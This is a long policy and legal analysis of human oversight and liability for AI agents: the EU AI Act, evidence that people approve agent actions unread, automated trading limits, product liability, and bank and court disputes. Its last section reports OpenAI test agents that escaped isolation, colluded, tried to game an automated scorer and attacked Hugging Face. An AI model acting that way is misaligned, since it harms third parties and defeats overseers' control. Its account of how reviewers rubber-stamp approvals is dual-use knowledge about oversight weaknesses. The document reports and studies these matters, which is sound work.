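Whether Article 14 applies depends on what people use an agent for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises developers to ask which uses are reasonably foreseeable, rather than whether their technology is high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include hiring, access to education, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that writes software, researches a market or pays invoices normally falls outside the list, even if it works unsupervised for a week. Agents that trade shares normally fall outside it too, and the EU regulates them through its financial market rules.

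According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, the Act does not cover private use, research and testing before a system goes on the market, or systems developed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can sort job applications and book flights. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the developer rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A developer that consistently excludes high-risk uses can avoid the duties that come with them, but a deployer that then uses the agent to sort job applications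 anyway takes on the developer's obligations.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the annotated text of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028. Until those dates, Article 14 raises the cost of unsupervised operation only for companies that prepare early. Evidence on whether it will work has to come from other settings where people already approve a machine's actions.

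### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The concern that a person may be in charge only in name took its present form in the debate on autonomous weapons. The British government had said that its weapons would remain under human control. In a 2013 briefing, the British campaign group Article 36 replied that this meant little until someone defined control, and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, and many of them adopted the phrase.

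In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". They argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control over the weapon.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further in 2018, arguing that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The system must respond to their relevant reasons and to the facts around it, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A person can meet this standard without approving each action. Someone who thinks hard about an agent's limits before it starts may have more control than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times.

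*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Article 14, arguing that oversight arranged in advance can be effective in the Act's sense, provided that people can inspect what the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues are less hopeful about the tools this would need. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent a payment or published a document.

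### Responsibility without control

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some banned decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. They often deferred to bad recommendations, and often made decisions worse when they overruled the algorithm. The policies also gave governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, because having an official involved made the algorithms look safe. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they use an algorithm.

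*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology and its maker. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it had only received the signal to close, yet many accounts blamed the operators. The pattern also fits the later case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

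This gives a company a reason to keep an overseer who prevents no harm but can take part of the blame in court, as the driver did in the Tesla case. This reason is weaker when the overseer is an employee, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence.

### How often people read what they approve

The best data on this come from coding agents, many of which ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

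Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six that the check let through, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

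Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It was about to replace manual approval with the automated check, and business customers that had adopted the check were submitting about 25% more code changes. The testers were also in a practice environment, where deleting a database would have hurt nobody, and people might read more carefully when mistakes can do real harm. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because they didn't change between the start and the end.

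Developers working on real projects report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action. 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share who often approved at least one kind without close review was only slightly lower, at 61%.

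Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the survey can't show what caused it. Still, the results give little reason to think that an overseer who is aware of automation bias will resist it.

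Manual approval also declines with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had replaced manual approval with monitoring. Others may have been tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, which is a problem for any tool that learns from past approvals which actions it may take without approval.

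Some approval requests are hard to judge even for a person who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not contain enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

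People can put effort into checking an agent's work and still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed much the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Live supervision reduced harm in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which had people watch agents use manipulative websites. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But watching also narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missing some of the actions.

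People consider some approval requests more carefully than others. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. The higher figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, because a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Fewer, better-timed interruptions would probably preserve more supervision than a long series of prompts.

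This evidence has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that little of it observes people at work. Coding agents also mostly fall outside Article 14, whose overseers must have training and authority. A trained credit officer with 20 cases a day may do much better than a programmer with 200 prompts.

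A regulator could find it hard to tell a careful overseer from a careless one, since both leave a log full of approvals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. Anthropic's experiment suggests testing overseers by planting dangerous requests in ordinary work and counting the refusals. Airports already test security screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

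### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Share trading became too fast for people to approve each trade long before AI agents existed. In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how one installation error nearly destroyed the firm.

In late July, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had turned on the old code. The old code was supposed to stop trading when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares without retesting the old code.

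On August 1, 212 small customer orders set off the old code. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff at Knight were watching as this happened and had the authority to intervene, but they did not have enough time or information. They saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed no limits, gave no alerts, fell behind in heavy trading and could not stop orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed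 the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too.

The incident also complicates the case for liability. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to be careful. Yet it had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, although the SEC concluded that a double-check could have prevented the loss. A company can underinvest in a precaution that costs an hour's wages if nobody there has imagined the failure. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records the SEC's penalty as $12 million, far less than the loss.

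### Automated limits under the broker's control

The SEC penalised Knight under the Market Access Rule, which already applied when the loss occurred. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without passing orders through the broker's systems, so a broker could be legally responsible for trades it could not see or stop.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended this practice. Brokers must have automated controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. With narrow exceptions for customers that are brokers themselves, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. The rule gives other duties to people, requiring surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of completed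 trades, the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive to certify that they comply.

Nobody has to approve individual trades, because programs can place orders far faster than a person can review them. In the SEC's example, a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. A person who took five seconds to approve each order would need about 167 hours to get through them all.

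Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second, so a working block would have stopped the trading before anyone could finish reading an alert.

The rule still requires a signed certification, and Knight's was defective. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

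A trading error at Citigroup in London shows the difference between a limit and a request for approval. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went through after the trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, which the trader was not required to scroll down and read in full. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

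### What each kind of control costs

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works on its own. The extent depends on the kind of control and the length of the task.

**Example – Controlling an agent that takes one step a minute**

The deployer runs 50,000 tasks a year. A reviewer costs €60 an hour. Careful approval takes two minutes per step, while clicking "approve" without reading takes two seconds. Automated limits cost €100,000 a year to build and maintain.

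| Control | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval of every step | €40.00 | €400.00 | €4,000.00 |
| One person watching ten agents | €2.00 | €20.00 | €200.00 |
| Clicking "approve" unread | €0.67 | €6.67 | €66.67 |
| Automated limits | €2.00 | €2.00 | €2.00 |

Human control costs more as tasks get longer, while the cost of automated limits hardly changes. Article 14 could lead to any of the first three rows, depending on how strictly regulators read "effectively". If they accept unread approvals, the rule adds €6.67 to the cost of a 200-step task and leaves the agent unsupervised in practice. If they insist on careful approval, a deployer that cheats saves about €393 a task, or nearly €20 million a year. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million is €15 million, so the fine might not deter it even if it were sure to be caught. National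 authorities can also order a system off the market, which could hurt more than the fine, as Cruise's loss of its permits did.

The Market Access Rule adds a small cost to every task and does not distinguish between supervised and unsupervised trading. It limits the loss from a single failure but is not meant to make unsupervised trading unprofitable. Limiting the loss also reduces how much money a human reviewer could save, so a company with good automated limits has less financial reason to keep one.

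A deployer can combine the two designs by using automated limits for routine actions and requiring human approval for a few consequential ones. The company, a regulator or an insurer using a model could choose which actions need approval. If a 2,000-step task contains five such actions, careful approval costs €10, compared with €4,000 for approving every step. The reviewer is also more likely to read five requests than 2,000.

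This works when someone can express the danger as a number or a short list of forbidden actions. A deployer can cap the payments an agent makes, the records it deletes or the servers it shuts down. No cap would block a wrong cost forecast, because the forecast looks like any other document. Somebody has to check the work against the data, and for a long research task this checking is the most expensive kind of control in the table.

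## The EU's product liability law and the losses it leaves to contract

Oversight rules and automated limits apply before an agent does harm. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 partly determines who bears the loss afterwards, by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

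The new directive helps people whom an agent injures or whose property it damages, but not people who only lose money. Financial loss alone is probably the most common harm from an office agent, and who bears it depends on national law, contracts and the policies of banks and websites.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether the customer installs it, accesses it through the cloud or rents it as a service. Under the directive, the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own brand, builds an agent for its own use, or substantially modifies an agent outside the original developer's control and puts it into service.

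A company that only uses an agent it bought is not on the list of liable parties, so it can drop human review without becoming liable under this directive. An injured person may still be able to sue it for negligence under national law.

The directive excludes free, open-source software released outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and that line could be hard to draw for AI. If an agent switches off the heating in January and a pipe bursts, the software's operation caused the damage. If a person follows an agent's bad medical advice, the developer may argue that information caused the harm. The person could reply that the advice came from a defective AI system, which is a product.

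### How a court judges a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. An agent that writes poor reports is not defective for that reason alone, because this definition does not cover usefulness.

Under the EU's product liability law, warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. The European Parliament and Council say a court should also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration. An injured person could use this reasoning against a developer whose safety design relies on someone reading hundreds of approval requests, because there is now good evidence that people stop reading them.

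The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody programmed or predicted its agent's behaviour.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. They lose this defence if the defect came from software under their control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers keeps control for as long as the agent is in use.

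Suppose a developer releases an agent in January 2027 that asks before deleting files, and a faulty update in June stops it from asking. If the agent deletes someone's family photos in July, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

A substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it results from the system's own learning, and restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims. An agent that went on sale before December 2026 could therefore come under the new directive after a major upgrade.

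### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard when the evidence sits in the developer's logs, so the directive gives claimants several kinds of help:

- **Disclosure.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
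- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumed causal link.** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex cases.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

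The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions, so the burden of proof has not simply moved to the other side.

The presumption about safety rules could strengthen Article 14 of the AI Act. If a high-risk system lacks the oversight functions that Article 14 requires, a person it injures could ask the court to presume a defect. Once those requirements apply, a developer that neglects them would risk paying damages as well as a fine. The same presumption covers products that lack legally required logs.

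Developers have a defence if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which leaves a gap for harm during testing. They also have one if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A company that supplies only a component, such as the model inside another company's agent, is not liable if it shows that the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions caused the defect.

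Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. For software, this test covers the time when the developer controls updates, so a developer may lose the defence for a flaw that was undiscoverable at launch as research advances. A developer could hardly use the defence for a well-known problem such as invented facts. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product.

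Poor supervision by a deployer does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person. If a deployer switches off approval requests and a defective agent injures a passer-by, the passer-by can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover some of it from the deployer under national law. The Florida jury in the Tesla case, by contrast, assigned two-thirds of the compensatory damages to the driver. Under the directive, a court can reduce the award when the injured person was also at fault, for example by ignoring a safety update.

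### The damage it covers

Only natural persons can claim, so a company that loses its database to a defective agent has to look elsewhere.

| Type of loss | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person | Death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Privacy infringements or discrimination on their own |
| Property | Private property, including property also used for work | The defective product itself; property used only for work |
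| Data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for work, even partly |
| Money | Losses that follow from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury | Pure economic loss |

Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, it should not by itself trigger liability, but the directive does not stop people from claiming it under other laws.

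**Example – Four mistakes by one agent**

A self-employed designer uses an agent to run a household and a small business. A defect in the agent causes four mistakes, each costing the designer €5,000.

| Mistake | Can the designer claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Switches off the heating; a pipe bursts and ruins the living-room floor | Yes, for damaged property |
| Deletes family photos that an expert has to recover | Yes, for private data |
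| Deletes drawings for a client | No, because the data are for work |
| Pays a fraudulent invoice | No, because only money is lost |

### Why liability for defects is narrower than liability for an agent's actions

Under the directive, a claimant must show that the agent was less safe than the public has a right to expect, and an agent that fails in one task out of 2,000 may well be safe enough. An employer, by contrast, usually has to pay for an employee's negligence, even after choosing and training the person well. An agent can also cause harm while working exactly as it should. If it orders the peanut snacks its user asked for and a guest has an allergic reaction, the agent is probably not defective.

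The directive also puts the cost on the developer, although the deployer usually decides how closely to supervise. In the earlier example of a $50,000 failure, review cost the deployer $40 a task and prevented $75 of expected harm. Suppose all of that harm is physical, every failure results from a defect, and the injured people recover everything from the developer. Dropping review then saves the deployer $40 a task and costs the developer an extra $75 in expected compensation.

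The developer can pass this incentive on to deployers by charging more to those who run the agent without review, by recovering damages from them, or by designing the agent to stop for approval. If it raises the price equally for everyone, a deployer still gains by dropping review.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt more directly with the deployer. It was meant to help people who sue for carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company was at fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that its fault led to what the AI system did. A deployer of a high-risk system could have been found at fault for failing to monitor it according to the instructions.

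The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable. But businesses as well as individuals could have used it, and it would have covered whatever damage national law recognised, which in some countries includes pure economic loss.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on the European Parliament's debate on 22 October 2026 about reviving it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, whose manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

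Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act, opposed more regulation, arguing that the Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The split also runs within parties, as Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's group, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

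Neither side's argument quite addresses the financial losses that the new product liability directive leaves out. A phone charger that starts a fire causes physical damage, and the directive already covers software that does the same. On the other side, the AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine does not repay the person who lost money. Kokalari's side could answer that national law already lets people sue careless companies, and that it makes sense to see how the directive works before adding another law. That argument is reasonable for injuries but weaker for a wrong payment or a bad cost forecast, which the directive will not cover however well it works.

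### Air Canada and its chatbot

Ordinary law can still make a company pay for lost money, as a small Canadian case shows. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for about C$1,640 and then applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after the trip.

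Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website over another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

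Air Canada, the deployer, bore the cost and could decide how closely to supervise the chatbot, but the award gave it little reason to have a person oversee the replies. If checking each reply before the customer saw it cost C$1, checking would have saved money only if more than one reply in about 650 led to a loss like this one. Few customers take a complaint that far, so the share of wrong replies would have to be higher still. Air Canada could have prevented the error much more cheaply by making the chatbot quote the official policy.

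The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement rather than an action such as a payment. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had not produced the contract terms it might have relied on. A company with a clear disclaimer might have a stronger defence, although consumer law limits what a disclaimer can exclude.

### What developers disclaim

A deployer that has to pay its customer may try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms usually prevent it from recovering much. In its terms of use from December 2024 for users outside Europe, OpenAI offered its services "as is" and limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. It also told users to check the output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate.

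Suppose a small business pays $200 a month for an agent under a limit like this. The agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account, and the bank cannot get it back. Even if the developer was at fault, the business could recover at most $2,400 and would bear the other 95% or so. In the earlier example, review was worth its cost once the deployer bore more than about 53% of the harm. Disclaimers can therefore give a deployer more reason to supervise the agent, because they leave the loss with the company that decides whether anyone checks its work.

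They also give the developer less reason to prevent failures, since it owes almost nothing for them. The developer usually knows more than the deployer about how often its agent fails, and can fix a fault for every customer at once. A disclaimer encourages the deployer to supervise the agent only if the deployer suffers the loss or has to compensate whoever does. If the agent's mistake costs a stranger money and the stranger has no claim, neither company has a financial reason to prevent it.

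A developer cannot use its contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person for damage that the new EU directive covers. *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, points out that the United States has no federal law that fully divides responsibility between developers, deployers and users. It also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed immunity for AI companies in September 2026. He told a House committee that the best way to ensure safety was to make developers answer for their products.

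### Banks that block agents and leave customers with the loss

Consumers now use AI agents for their personal finances. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. Users can connect it to their financial accounts through the data company Plaid to get advice on balances, spending and investments. Other services let an agent log in with the customer's password and move money.

JPMorgan Chase blocks some of these services. On an earnings call on 13 October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Executives added that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details did something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). That remark did not change any customer's contract, but *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal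 AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that banks are already rewriting their terms to ban such agents.

It is not clear how much harm the agents have done. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that unvetted agents were reaching accounts at US banks. According to EconoTimes's summary of the story, some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, and some had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

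The banks' legal position depends partly on Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts. A customer who quickly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses at most $50. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that this rule shifts liability to customers who share a password with an agent.

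That is disputable. An agent is not a person, although the company that runs it may count as one. Federal law also bars customers from waiving their rights under the rule, so new terms of service alone cannot settle the question. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). European customers would not recover the money under the new product liability directive either, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

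If the banks are right, the customer bears the loss but has only limited control over the agent's supervision. The customer can refuse to share a password or can watch the agent work, but the agent's developer decides whether it asks before each payment. The bank, which would not bear the loss, can require approval for every transfer or refuse the agent altogether.

Banks are using that power in different ways. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person involved in authorising transfers out of an account, according to 财联社. The broker Charles Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside AI models read balances and research but not transfer money. In Germany, Scalable Capital lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals (Hong (2026), in *You don’t want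 rogue agents*).

These restrictions affect unsupervised operation more than the threat of liability does. A customer who expects to lose $5,000 once in every 10,000 payments would lose an average of 50 cents a payment, and may accept that to save time. If the bank blocks the agent, whatever its motives, the customer cannot make that choice. But the bank can only block an agent it recognises, and an agent with a customer's password can look much like the customer. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

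### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission while posing as an ordinary browser. A lower court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the agent out while the case continued.

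The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

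Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The agent can keep shopping while the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The ruling against Amazon over Perplexity's AI shopping agent makes it harder for a website to use hacking law to exclude an agent that a customer has sent. It does not stop a bank or a shop from using technical barriers, and Amazon may still win at trial. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that websites now face agents that no statute lets them bar, because the court ruled on a preliminary injunction and on particular claims.

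The case is about access, so it does not decide who pays when an agent orders the wrong television. If courts applied the same reasoning to purchases, they would treat the order as the user's own, and the user would bear the cost of any mistake that the seller's returns policy did not cover. Users can catch most of these mistakes by confirming each order before paying, but if they let the agent restock the kitchen for a month, they may find the mistakes only on the card statement. How often the agent asks for confirmation depends largely on how Perplexity designs it.

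## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot and Perplexity's shopping agent, they were not working for customers. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the way it runs such tests. He relies on two general state laws, neither of which mentions AI.

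### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack software. To measure this accurately, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

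About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate anyway, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report. They had over a thousand very long logs to read, so they left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

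The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained "limited private data" and login details for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on the servers, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

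The agents were trying to pass a test. Some had impossible tasks because the test contained errors, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. It gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. The agents worked unsupervised for days and did serious harm without having a long-term goal.

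### California's claims and OpenAI's reply

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers or interferes with the community at large. Bonta also claims that OpenAI deceived people. The company had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but Bonta alleges that it failed to follow its own policies.

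Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their protections, and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape from. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly refused to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

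Bonta alleges that, besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not break that number down, so it is unclear how many incidents affected anyone outside the company.

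*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

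OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes this, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

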